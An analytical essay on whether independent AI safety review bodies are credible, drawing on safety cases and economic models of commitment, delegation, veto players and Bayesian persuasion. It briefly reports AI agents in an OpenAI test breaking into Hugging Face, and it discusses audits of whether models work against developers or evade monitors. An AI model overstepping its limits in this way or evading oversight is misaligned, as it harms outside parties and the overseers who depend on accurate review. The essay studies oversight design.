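# Independent review bodies for AI safety and whether their verdicts are credible

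## What an AI review body does and what would make it credible

An independent review body for AI safety is an organisation outside the development team that judges whether an AI system is safe enough, or whether the developer's case for its safety is good enough. It may be a government agency, a commercial auditor or a non-profit laboratory. Most of the debate is about reviewing the few companies that build *frontier* systems, the most capable current general-purpose models. The best known of these companies are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

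The demand for independent review bodies comes from a conflict of interest. A developer knows more about its model than anyone else, but it loses ground to rivals every week it delays release. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that more public disclosure cannot solve this problem, because many safety-relevant details are legitimately confidential and require expertise to interpret. An outsider therefore has to examine the confidential material and report to people who will never see it, and those people need a reason to believe the report.

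### A safety case in miniature

Developers write much of what a reviewer examines. A *risk report* is a developer's own assessment of the risks its models pose, in whatever form the developer finds convenient. A *safety case* is stricter. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

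The following invented example uses what Buhl and colleagues call an inability argument. A developer wants to sell online access to a model, and the worry is that a customer will use it to attack a power grid.

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | Sold through online accounts with its filters on, the model does not pose an unacceptable risk of helping an amateur shut down a power grid |
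| Sub-claim A | An amateur cannot shut down a grid without help in finding an unknown flaw in its control software |
| Evidence for A | Interviews with grid engineers; a study of past attacks |
| Sub-claim B | The model cannot find such flaws |
| Evidence for B | The model failed all forty test tasks; outside hackers could not coax it into succeeding |
| Doubt that would defeat B | The testers gave the model one hour and no software tools, while a customer can give it a week and a full set |

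The argument connects the rows: if an amateur needs this help and the model cannot give it, the model does not make the attack possible. Safety engineers call a doubt of the kind in the last row a *defeater*. The model did fail forty tasks, but because of the defeater, we can't conclude from those failures that it is unable to find flaws. Sub-claim A can also be challenged. One past case in which an amateur blacked out a city with a stolen password would disprove it, however good the tests for B were. Looking for defeaters is a large part of a reviewer's job. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) found both kinds of problem in a real case.

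The top claim also needs to define "unacceptable", preferably with a number. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues set the limit at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least a thousand people. The developer bears the burden of proof, so the system counts as unsafe until the argument is convincing. Usually the developer writes the case, a reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker such as a company board or a regulator decides, though sometimes one body both reviews and decides.

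Engineers from older industries have reservations about how AI developers have adopted safety cases. Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases mostly justify a finished model by its test results. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, rather than because its test flights were uneventful. Their field uses the term "paper safety" for a case assembled at the end to confirm a decision already made. If they are right, a review body that first sees a model the week before release has missed much of what it should be judging.

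### Advising, publishing, certifying, vetoing

Review bodies differ widely in what they may do with their conclusions, and the weakest power is to advise. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI systems for the US government, works through voluntary agreements with developers, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. It can tell the government and the company what it found, but a voluntary agreement gives it no power over a release.

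A reviewer may also publish its judgement, which informs customers, journalists and legislators. In November 2026 Apollo Research, which tests models for safety risks, agreed to spend four months inside OpenAI and publish two reports. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reproduces the terms. Apollo will assess four claims, including that training did not reward models for working against their developers and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind any such attempt. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

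*Certification* is a reviewer's formal statement that a system or developer meets a stated standard. It lets an insurer or a buyer act without reading the safety case. One design for such a reviewer is the *independent verification organization* (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to check AI developers or systems against public safety goals.

A *veto* is the power to stop a training run, deployment or release until the reviewer agrees. The United States used something close to one in June 2026, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to disable its new model Fable 5. The department acted without a standing review body. According to the legal publication Lawfare, the government later lifted the restriction after informal negotiations. In July, Eastland and Cook reported in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*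 that complaints about such ad hoc interventions had led officials to consider a permanent independent regulator. A licensing scheme combines certification with a veto. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* proposes one in which approved private auditors examine each frontier model and a government body grants or refuses the licence based on their audits.

The more power a review body has, the more pressure it will face. Private advice costs a developer little, so few people have a reason to suppress it. A veto over a finished model can cost months of sales, so everyone with a stake in the release will pressure the body that holds it.

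### Commitment, competence and access

A review body's credibility depends on its commitment, competence and access, and it can have any two of these while lacking the third. *Commitment* is whether the body will reject a system even when it has a lot to lose by doing so. *Competence* is whether it can tell a safe system from an unsafe one, and *access* is whether it sees the true evidence. Brundage and colleagues also treat an auditor's independence, expertise and access to non-public information as separate requirements.

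OpenAI gives its outside assessors weak access. An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to some internal systems and staff. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised such evaluators "employee-like access", and in November the company named four organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz, who criticises the arrangement, still calls them credible partners, and Apollo's publication terms give it some protection against pressure to soften a finding. But OpenAI selects the staff Apollo may speak with and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, notes in Boise State Public Radio's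 *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangement, and that assessors may ask to speak to other employees.

In such a setting the reviewer works from *developer-controlled evidence*, meaning that the developer under review picks the tests, supplies the model or data, or decides what the reviewer may see or publish. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three kinds: access to the model, information about it, and time. An evaluator with *black-box* access can only put questions to the model and read its output, while one with *white-box* access can also inspect its internal workings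 and retrain it. Time can be the tightest limit. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Competence was the main gap in an investigation earlier in 2026. In July a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was running in a test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit went into OpenAI to find out what had happened, and they published their findings. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later admitted that they lacked good ways to understand what many agents working together are doing and trying to achieve, Mother Jones reports. Having only six days on site also limited the investigators, but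 more time alone would not have given them the methods they lacked.

The clearest example of the need for commitment comes from banking. Teams of American bank examiners work inside the banks they supervise, attend meetings, read internal documents and can order a bank to correct a fault. Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, recommends the same model for AI companies in *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بحاجة إلى «رقابة لصيقة»* (roughly, "AI companies need close supervision"), but he concedes that bank supervisors have at times used their access to identify a danger and then taken no effective action.

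Funding for research and salaries can make a review body more competent, and a contract or statute can give it more access. Its commitment to honest verdicts depends on who can punish it for unwelcome ones.

### Insulation and the power to override

*Insulation* is the protection from pressure that a reviewer gets from its appointments, dismissal rules, budget and legal standing. For private evaluators, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, lists the essentials: no ownership by a frontier company, no other significant business with one, no payment that depends on the findings, and full editorial control. Public bodies usually rely on fixed terms, a secure budget and a rule that members can be removed only for misconduct or neglect.

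Insulation should reduce the risk of *capture*, in which a reviewer comes to serve the party it reviews. Even without bribery, a reviewer who depends on the developer for the next contract, or who has shared its offices for years, may start to see things the developer's way. Hughes therefore wants chief examiners of AI companies to move on after three years, compared with a limit of five in US national bank supervision.

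A review body also has to be insulated from governments. An *override* is the power of a government, board or company to set a reviewer's decision aside, and dismissing the reviewer can have the same effect. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the president may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, although the law had since 1914 allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The ruling left the independence of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, intact for now, according to Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, Sunstein (2026) sees a good argument for making a new AI regulator independent but thinks Congress probably no longer has the authority to do so. As a fallback, he suggests that the president publicly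 agree to respect its members' tenure, though he grants that nobody could enforce this.

That fallback falls short of a *credible commitment*, a promise that others have reason to believe because breaking it later would be impossible or too damaging to whoever made it. One way to make a promise harder to break is to add *veto players*, people or institutions whose agreement is needed to change a policy or abolish a body. If a president, two legislative chambers and a court must all agree before a regulator can be abolished, it is harder to pressure the regulator over its verdicts.

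An independent reviewer should still be accountable. The common compromise is *constrained discretion*, in which the reviewer is free to judge each case within a fixed goal but must explain any departure from it. For example, a legislature might set a limit on risk, and an AI review body might then choose its own tests for each model and publish its reasons whenever it allowed an exception.

### Why central banks, and a first doubt

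Constrained discretion is familiar from central banking. The Bank of England, for instance, has set interest rates on its own since 1997 in pursuit of an inflation target that the government gives it. Central banks are the usual comparison for any attempt to make a promise believable by handing it to somebody else, because they deal with a well-studied case of *time inconsistency*, the situation in which the best plan to announce today is no longer the best one to follow when the moment comes. A government promises low inflation, and is then tempted to allow a little more before an election. A developer that promises to hold back any model that fails a safety test faces a similar temptation on the day a model fails and a rival is about to release. Many countries have also insulated their central banks, at different dates and to different degrees, which gives researchers something to compare.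 (Hughes's bank examiners are a separate matter. They inspect individual banks, whereas this comparison concerns the setting of interest rates.)

The first doubt about the comparison with central banks is that a model's safety, unlike inflation, is not directly observed. Statistical offices publish inflation every month, so people soon find out if a central bank breaks its word, and a bank that keeps it builds a record anyone can check. Tests of a model show what it did on particular tasks, but the safety claim is usually about what it can't or wouldn't do elsewhere.

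Waiting for accidents does not help much either. With the sketched limit of one catastrophe in ten million years, an observer would need about thirty million years without a catastrophe to be 95 per cent confident that a constant risk lay below the limit. No model stays the same for even one year, and Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an audit misleading within days or weeks. A lenient reviewer and a strict one may therefore have equally clean records for a long time, and outsiders cannot tell them apart from the record alone.

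### What each kind of evidence can show

Nobody can score AI reviewers directly on their results, so the evidence for or against them is indirect. Formal models show what follows from stated assumptions, such as when a veto makes a promise believable and when the reviewed party can exploit it, but not how often those assumptions hold. Cross-country data on central banks and on checks and balances can show whether insulated institutions are correlated with kept promises over decades, but countries that choose to insulate an institution might have kept their promises anyway.

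Field experiments on auditors come closer to showing cause and effect. Researchers randomly vary who picks or pays the auditor, then check the auditor's reports against independent measurements. This lets them isolate the effect of the auditor's dependence on whoever picks or pays it. But the result comes from the industry studied, where the truth could be measured. Case histories of certifiers in other industries show how reviews fail from the inside, including in ways no model predicted. Investigators mostly write them after disasters, though, so they are little help in estimating how common failure is.

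Experiments on AI audits test whether an owner who controls the model or the data can deceive an auditor who follows a given procedure. A successful deception proves that the procedure is unsafe to rely on, but it does not show whether real developers deceive their auditors. The only evidence about actual companies and their reviewers is the record of promises, reviews, contracts and laws, which covers few of them over a few years.

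## Models of promises, delegation and vetoes

### Why governments break sincere promises

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes a government that would prefer nobody lived on a certain flood plain, so it announces that it will never build dams there. Families may rightly ignore the announcement, because they can work out in advance that once houses stand on the plain, protecting them will be better than letting them flood. So they build, and army engineers then build the dams. The government meant what it said and acted sensibly at every step, yet it pays for dams that a law against building houses there would have made unnecessary.

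Kydland and Prescott call a policy *consistent* if, in every period, it is the best choice given what people have already done and given that policymakers will choose in the same way later. The best overall plan often fails this test. For example, refusing to build dams is valuable partly because it keeps families away, but it loses that part of its value once families have arrived. The problem arises even though the government considers the whole future each time it chooses, and it can arise without any conflict between the government and its citizens. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that it occurs even in a society of identical households.

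### The inflation bias

The best-known application is to inflation. Workers and firms agree wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms, firms hire more people and unemployment falls. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) gives the relationship in one line:

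u = uₙ − α(π − πᵉ)

Here u is unemployment, π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected. The natural rate uₙ is the unemployment that remains when expectations turn out right, and α measures how far a surprise lowers unemployment. The policymaker tries to minimise a loss that grows with both unemployment and inflation:

L = ½(u − k·uₙ)² + ½γπ²

The weight γ measures how much the policymaker dislikes inflation. Because k is less than 1, the policymaker aims for unemployment below the natural rate. In *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, Barro and Gordon (1981) justify this target on the grounds that taxes and unemployment benefits push unemployment above its efficient level. The policymaker in their model therefore has the same goals as the public.

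By the time the policymaker acts, people have formed their expectations, so it treats πᵉ as fixed. A little more inflation brings a benefit of α(u − k·uₙ) through lower unemployment and a cost of γπ. The policymaker raises inflation until the two are equal:

γπ = α(u − k·uₙ)

But people understand the policymaker's position and expect exactly the inflation it will choose. There is then no surprise, so unemployment stays at uₙ, and substituting uₙ for u gives

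π = α(1 − k)uₙ / γ

This is the *inflation bias*, in which the country has inflation but unemployment is no lower than it would have been with stable prices.

As an invented example of the trap, suppose the natural rate is 6 per cent, the policymaker's target is 4 per cent, α = 1 and γ = ½. The bias is then 4 per cent.

| People expect | The policymaker delivers | Unemployment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
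| No inflation | No inflation | 6% | 2 |
| No inflation | 1.3% inflation, the most tempting surprise | 4.7% | 0.7 |
| 4% inflation | 4% inflation | 6% | 6 |
| 4% inflation | No inflation | 10% | 18 |

A policymaker whom people trust does best by cheating them a little. People know this, so they don't trust the policymaker, and the loss settles at 6 when it could have been 2. Good intentions alone don't solve this, because if the policymaker delivers stable prices while everyone expects 4 per cent inflation, wages are too high and unemployment jumps to 10 per cent.

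A good reputation can partly solve the problem, because a policymaker who cheats this year will face distrust next year. *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) gives an example in which inflation settles between the ideal rate and the rate with the full bias, and is closer to the latter when the policymaker cares less about the future. This is discouraging for AI, because a developer that expects the next two years to decide who dominates the industry has little reason to protect its reputation for the years after that.

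### What delegation gains and gives up

The simplest way to bind a policymaker is to write the right policy into law. Rogoff's 1986 conference paper, *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, explains why economists looked for something less rigid. No legislature can foresee every shock. If it adds a vague exception for emergencies, governments will abuse it, and if it spells out every contingency, outsiders will struggle to check whether anyone is following the law. A statute listing the tests an AI model must pass would have the same weakness, since developers and evaluators keep finding flaws in old tests.

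Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, had already proposed an alternative, which is to hand the decision to somebody with different preferences. He shows that society can gain by appointing a "conservative" central banker, one who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In the invented example, raising γ from ½ to 2 cuts the bias from 4 per cent to 1. The drawback is that this banker does less to limit unemployment after a shock. Suppose a jump in oil prices would add 3 points to unemployment if the bank did nothing. A banker with the public's preferences would let inflation rise by 2 points and unemployment by 1. The conservative banker would allow only 1 point of extra inflation, so unemployment would rise by 2. Rogoff concludes that the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation.

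A review body that weighs harm more heavily than the public does would resist pressure to approve a dangerous model, but it might also hold back a model that hospitals badly needed during an epidemic. Independent central banks may have had a similar drawback. Hansen, in *The Economic Consequences of Banking Crises*, finds that banking crises raise unemployment more where central banks are highly independent, and blames their narrow focus on inflation. However, Eijffinger and Schaling (1995), in *Optimal Commitment in an Open Economy*, calculate that a country should make its central bank more independent when surprise inflation would bring larger benefits and so be more tempting.

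The public also has to be able to recognise a conservative. Rogoff suggests looking at a candidate's career, friends and past statements. These would probably be harder to interpret in AI, where many of the people competent to review a frontier model have worked for a developer or may want to.

Another approach changes the banker's pay rather than the banker's preferences. *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* (Walsh 1995) shows that a contract tied to actual inflation can remove the bias completely. In the example, the contract would penalize the banker 2 units of loss for each point of inflation, which exactly cancels the temptation to create surprise inflation. Because the penalty per point is constant, it doesn't change the banker's response to an oil shock, so in theory society gives up no flexibility.

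But Walsh's contract needs an outcome that everyone can measure, and serious AI accidents are too rare to serve as one. The contract also works only because the banker already cares about unemployment. A reviewer who lost money after accidents and gained nothing from useful models would reject everything. Even for central banks, somebody has to enforce the contract. Ainowaihi and Levine point out that renegotiating will sometimes suit everyone who signed it, which destroys its value as a binding promise. They add that the public can easily see a renegotiation, so the damage to the government's reputation may be enough to deter one.

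In 1992 Susanne Lohmann proposed keeping the conservative banker but letting the government dismiss him at some loss to itself. In ordinary years that loss is greater than anything the government could gain, so it leaves the banker alone. In an extreme shock the gain would be greater than the loss. The banker knows this and gives way just enough to keep his job. Society regains flexibility when it needs it most but loses some credibility, because everyone knows the banker will yield under enough pressure. The government would rarely use its power to dismiss him, but that power would still shape his decisions. For an AI review body, a record with no overrides could therefore reflect either real independence or a habit of approving whatever the government would have insisted on.

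Ben Bernanke and Frederic Mishkin described inflation targeting as "constrained discretion" in 1997. Under the Bank of England's version, the governor must publicly explain any miss of more than one percentage point. The bank can respond to shocks as it sees fit, provided it can justify the response, but nothing prevents it from missing the target. Svensson's *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* shows that under some conditions a target can have the same effect as Walsh's contract. The government has to set the target below the inflation rate it wants, by the amount of the bias. In the example, that would mean a target of minus 4 per cent, which the bank would miss every year.

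Nobody could observe an AI review body's misses, so the duty to explain would have to apply to something visible, such as every approval of a model that had failed a published test.

### An override, worked through

In an invented example, a developer has promised to hold back any model that fails a safety test, and its newest model has failed. Releasing the model would gain the developer 10 and cause expected harm of 15. The developer would bear 3 of that harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, and other people would bear the remaining 12. The developer would gain 10 − 3 = 7 from the release, so it breaks its promise, although society loses 5 overall. A review body with a veto would block the release if it counted all the harm.

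The developer then appeals to the government. Suppose the government has the same stakes as the developer, because it wants the jobs and prestige and expects to take the blame for only a small part of the harm. Overriding the body would lead to losses from resignations, court cases and bad publicity. If those losses total 5, the government still comes out 2 ahead and overrides, but if they total 8, it would end up 1 behind, so it lets the verdict stand.

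Now suppose the override also needs the consent of a second party, perhaps a legislative chamber whose voters would bear the cost of 12. The chamber would lose 12 by consenting and gain nothing, so it refuses, and the override fails however little it costs. The government cannot buy the chamber's consent either, because it has at most 7 to offer.

The same protection causes a mistake if the model is more valuable. With a gain of 30 and the same harm of 15, releasing it would leave society 15 better off. A body that weighed benefits against harm would approve the release, but one with a mandate to consider only harm would still block it.

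| | Gain of 10 | Gain of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | −5 | +15 |
| Developer, or a government with the same stakes | +7 | +27 |
| That government, if an override costs 5 | +2, overrides | +22, overrides |
| That government, if an override costs 8 | −1, accepts the verdict | +19, overrides |
| Second party that bears 12 of the harm | −12, refuses consent | −12, refuses consent |

An override cost of 8 gives the right result in both columns, but this is partly luck. If the gain were 14, society would lose 1 from the release, but the government would still override because it would be 11 better off before subtracting the 8. A cost of 12, the harm that falls on other people, would sort every case correctly, because the government would then override only if the gain exceeded 15. But nobody can set a political cost that precisely, and the right figure changes from model to model.

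Requiring consent avoids guessing the right cost, but it blocks the valuable model along with the dangerous one. The government could get consent for the valuable model by compensating the second party, since a payment of, say, 15 would leave both better off. It could make this deal with a single chamber, but hardly with millions of people who each bear a little of the risk, many of them in other countries.

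Governments know that they may later regret a strong commitment. In *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992) say that a key reason policymakers avoid strong commitments on exchange rates is the loss they would suffer by breaking them. A government that expects some models to be worth 30 has the same reason to create a review body that it can override with little loss.

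Delay may be the most practical way to make overrides costly. Rogoff argues that an independent central bank is useful even if the legislature can later revoke its powers, as long as doing so takes time. The argument may be stronger for AI because a frontier model earns most in the months before rivals catch up, so an override that took six months could arrive after much of the gain had disappeared. The delay would be just as costly if the body had blocked the model by mistake.

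### The objection that delegation only moves the problem

McCallum's *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995) challenges the case for delegation. McCallum argues that if a government cannot bind itself, neither can the government and its central bank taken together. A contract may punish the banker for inflation, but the government, which wants the inflation, has to enforce it, so such contracts "merely relocate" the temptation. In the example above, if the government could override the review body without consequence, it would set aside every unwelcome verdict and the body would have no effect.

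McCallum also argues that a central bank can resist temptation without a binding commitment, because nothing prevents it from responding to recessions while keeping inflation low on average. By the same reasoning, the managers of an AI company could understand the temptation they face and decide not to act on it. They may well do so, but outsiders would still need a reason to expect it of these particular managers.

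Nine years earlier, Rogoff had considered a version of the relocation argument, that an independent central bank is a "mere veil" which the government will lift as soon as the two disagree. He took it seriously, but tentatively answered that legislatures move slowly and that some members will use their right to stall unless everyone wants the bank's decision reversed. Driffill and Rotondi's *Delegation of Monetary Policy* gives a more formal reply, based on the cost of dismissing a central banker and appointing another. It shows that, with such costs, more economies can sustain zero inflation with delegation than without it. McCallum's argument is therefore correct for a government that can overrule its agent at no cost, and it weakens as that cost rises.

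Political scientists attribute much of the difficulty of overruling a review body to disagreement among the politicians who could do it. George Tsebelis linked such disagreement to an agency's freedom in his 1995 work on veto players, and Gary Miller and Andrew Whitford took up the argument in 2016. Suppose that, on a strictness scale from 0 to 10, a president prefers 3 and a legislature prefers 7. If the review body's standard is 5, the president wants to loosen it and the legislature wants to tighten it, so they cannot agree on any change. The same is true of any standard between 3 and 7. If the body chose 9, both would prefer 7, and they would overrule it together.

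A review body's freedom therefore depends on how much its overseers disagree. Adding another veto player would widen the safe range if that player bore a different share of the harm, but not if it shared the president's opinions. If the popularity of a new AI model convinced every party that strict review was eliminating jobs, the safe range would shrink when the body most needed it.

A verdict's credibility also depends on the easiest way around it. Abolishing an agency by statute may require the agreement of three veto players, the president and both chambers of Congress. Dismissing its members requires only one if the president can do it alone, as the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling allows for the Federal Trade Commission.

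Deadlock also keeps bad arrangements in place. A central bank in a financial crisis may need the finance ministry's help, and divided politicians may fail to agree to provide it. An AI review body would need new money and legal powers as models changed, and would have to get them from the same divided politicians whose disagreements protected it. Those politicians would also have to agree to create the body in the first place.

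### Time inconsistency, a race or a disagreement

These models describe promises that fail because nothing binds the person who made them. A developer might have other reasons for releasing an AI model it had promised to hold back, and the remedy depends on the reason. Asking whether the developer would have accepted a veto in advance helps identify the reason. If its problem is time inconsistency, it would accept a veto that bound only itself. If it is in a race, it would accept a veto only if it also bound its rivals. If it believes its models are safe, it would see no point in either kind of veto.

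The hypothetical developer gains 7 from release because other people bear most of the harm. It would have wanted to release such a model all along, so it is not a pure case of time inconsistency. In Kydland and Prescott's examples, time inconsistency can arise even when nobody has selfish aims. Making the developer pay for all the harm would remove its temptation without the need for a promise, but a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

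Time inconsistency arises once trust has a value of its own. Suppose a credible promise to hold back unsafe models is worth 8 to the developer, because legislators regulate it more lightly and worried engineers agree to work there. Keeping the promise then brings 8, more than the 7 the developer would get from releasing the model without anyone's trust. But after the engineers have joined and the legislators have turned to other issues, the developer can release the model as well and collect 15. If everyone foresees this, nobody trusts the developer and it gets only 7. The developer would be better off under a review body that it could not overrule, and a national body that was hard enough to override could solve its problem.

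Governments may face a time inconsistency problem that resembles the flood plain example even more closely. A government announces that it will block unsafe models, but developers still borrow heavily, build data centres and sign contracts with hospitals and ministries. When a model then fails its review, blocking it might bankrupt a company on which much of the public sector depends, so the government lets it through. Investors who expect this outcome will put in more money early, which further weakens the government's threat. An insulated body that could not consider the developer's debts would help, for the same reason that a conservative central banker helps with inflation.

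In a race, a developer might be willing to hold its model back if its rivals did the same, but it will not do so alone. Anthropic's decision in 2026 to stop promising a pause when a competitor is close behind fits this description. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which two teams choose between safe and unsafe work. Safe work costs more, and unsafe work is faster by a factor s. The team that finishes first wins a large prize, but an unsafe winner has a probability p of losing everything in a disaster.

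When p is above 1 − 1/s, the teams would do better if both worked safely. But teams that copy whoever is succeeding end up working unsafely unless p is above 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast as safe work, these thresholds are about 33 and 78 per cent. Between them, the teams work unsafely even though they would all gain from working safely. Below 33 per cent, the teams do better by taking the risk, and a regulator that punished all unsafe work would make them worse off.

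Han and colleagues instead propose a voluntary pledge that takes effect only if both teams sign, with penalties for signing and then cheating. They report that such pledges lead to socially beneficial outcomes in every version of a short race they consider, whether the other team or an outside institution imposes the penalty. The institution doesn't have to know the true risk, because it punishes only broken pledges, but it does have to notice them. The model assumes that it can respond to unsafe work as soon as the next round. The model also understates the case for caution, since in a disaster the careless team loses its winnings but nobody outside the race is harmed. If outsiders suffered too, the range in which safe work was better for everyone would start well below 33 per cent.

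A national veto body could end a race among developers in its own country by holding them all to the same standard, but foreign rivals are harder to deal with. The model in the earlier example had a gain of 10 and a harm of 15. If there is an 80 per cent chance that a foreign company will soon release something equally dangerous, and a second release would add no further harm, blocking the domestic model reduces the expected harm by only 20 per cent of 15, or 3. An honest body that counted all the harm would approve the model, because 10 is more than 3. Blocking makes sense only if the chance of a foreign release is below one third.

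A foreign review body could reason the same way, and both countries would then approve models that neither wanted released. Greater independence would not help, since neither body is giving in to pressure. The countries would need a binding agreement and a way to check compliance. The conclusion depends on the assumption that the second release adds no harm. If each release brings its own harm, as it might when criminals use whichever model is easiest to reach, the national body should block as before, even if a foreign rival releases its model.

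Disagreement about risk is a different problem. Suppose release brings a gain of 10, and the developer puts the total harm at 4 while the review body puts it at 15. Release is then right on the developer's estimate and wrong on the body's. The developer may feel that it has broken no promise, because it thinks the failed test was a bad one. A veto settles who decides without establishing whose estimate is right. If the body knows no more than the developer, giving it discretion adds a delay and a second opinion no better than the first, and insulating it makes its mistakes harder to correct. Unlike a central bank, the review body has no published figure to settle the argument, and the developer owns much of the evidence the body needs.

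## Models of review when the reviewed party supplies the evidence

A developer that cannot overrule a review body may still be able to get the verdict it wants without lying or applying pressure. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how, using the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate a defendant, for instance which forensic tests to order, and must by law report everything the investigation finds. The judge is rational, knows that the prosecutor only wants a conviction, and knows exactly how the investigation worked. Even so, the prosecutor can win twice as many convictions as there are guilty defendants.

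### A lenient test and a rational reviewer

The same numbers can be applied to a safety review. Suppose that 30 of every 100 AI models that developers submit are safe, and that at first neither the developers nor the reviewer can tell which. The reviewer thinks approving an unsafe model is as bad as blocking a safe one, so it approves any model with at least a 50 per cent chance of being safe. Without a test, each model has only a 30 per cent chance of being safe, so the reviewer would block all 100.

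A fully informative test would pass the 30 safe models and fail the other 70. Suppose an hour of testing is enough to detect the danger in 40 of the unsafe models, but detecting it in the other 30 takes a week's work with proper tools. If the developer chooses the test, it will choose the one-hour version, which passes 60 models, 30 of them unsafe. The reviewer knows that some unsafe models pass, but it approves all 60 because a model that passes has a 50 per cent chance of being safe, which meets its threshold.

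This test does not help the reviewer make more correct decisions. The reviewer correctly blocks 40 models and correctly approves 30 safe ones, but it would also have been right about 70 models if it had blocked every model without examining any.

Suppose 30 per cent of models are safe and the reviewer approves a model only if it is at least 50 per cent likely to be safe. The developer can't push the approval rate above 60 per cent, because a rational reviewer's beliefs after a test must average out to its belief before the test. Under the developer's best test, models that fail have no chance of being safe and models that pass have a 50 per cent chance. If a share x passes, then 0.5x = 0.3, so x = 0.6. In general, if a share q of models is safe and the reviewer's bar is b, the developer can get at most q/b of them approved. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the developer's best test leaves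 the reviewer certain that the models it blocks are unsafe and only just willing to approve the rest.

The developer runs tests only because the reviewer would otherwise reject the model. If 60 of the 100 models were safe, a reviewer with the same approval threshold would approve all of them without evidence, and no developer would run a test that might change the reviewer's mind. Putting the burden of proof on the developer, as safety cases do, gives it a reason to produce evidence.

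### How far a strict reviewer can make up for a weak test

If the reviewer raises its bar from 50 to 90 per cent, the developer needs a test that lets through only one in 21 unsafe models. About 33 models then pass, and one in ten of those is unsafe.

| Who chooses the test | Chance of safety the reviewer requires | Models approved, of 100 | Unsafe models among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 50% | 60 | 30 |
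| Developer | 75% | 40 | 10 |
| Developer | 90% | 33.3 | 3.3 |
| Reviewer, with a fully informative test | Any of these | 30 | 0 |

A strict reviewer that has no say over the test therefore does nearly as well as one that designs a perfect test itself, but only if it is willing to enforce its standard. If it announces a bar of 90 per cent but would accept anything above 50, the developer can run a test slightly harder than the one-hour version and present a batch with slightly better than even odds, which the reviewer will then prefer to approve. Central bankers face the same problem, and Rogoff's remedy of appointing somebody stricter than the public would help here too.

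The benefit of strictness also depends on whether a good enough test is possible. Nobody has a fully informative safety test for frontier AI models. Suppose the best available test passes all 30 safe models but also one in five of the 70 unsafe ones. Then 44 models pass, each with a 68 per cent chance of being safe. A reviewer that requires a 50 per cent chance of safety would approve 14 unsafe models if it insisted on this test, compared with 30 if the developer chose the test. A reviewer that requires 90 per cent would block every model, including the 30 safe ones.

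The developer must know the reviewer's bar to exploit it. Robertson extends the courtroom example to an especially loss-averse judge and finds that a prosecutor who underestimates this aversion cannot persuade at all. Similarly, if a developer aims for 50 per cent and the reviewer requires 55, the reviewer blocks the whole batch. A reviewer could keep its bar secret so that cautious developers choose harder tests, but secrecy would be hard to reconcile with a duty to explain its decisions.

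The example also assumes that both sides agree that 30 per cent of models are safe, and such agreement is unlikely in AI. Alonso and Câmara, in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, study persuasion between people who start from different beliefs. If a developer sincerely thinks that 90 per cent of models are safe, it expects the perfect test to pass 90 in every 100 and the one-hour test to pass 94, so it has little to gain from the weaker test. If it insists on the weaker test for reasons other than cost or delay, the reviewer has grounds to doubt that it is as confident as it claims.

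### Results the reviewer never sees

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender, the party supplying the evidence, cannot distort or conceal a result once it is known. Of the model's assumptions, this one probably fits AI worst, because a developer can run tests in private and then decide which to mention.

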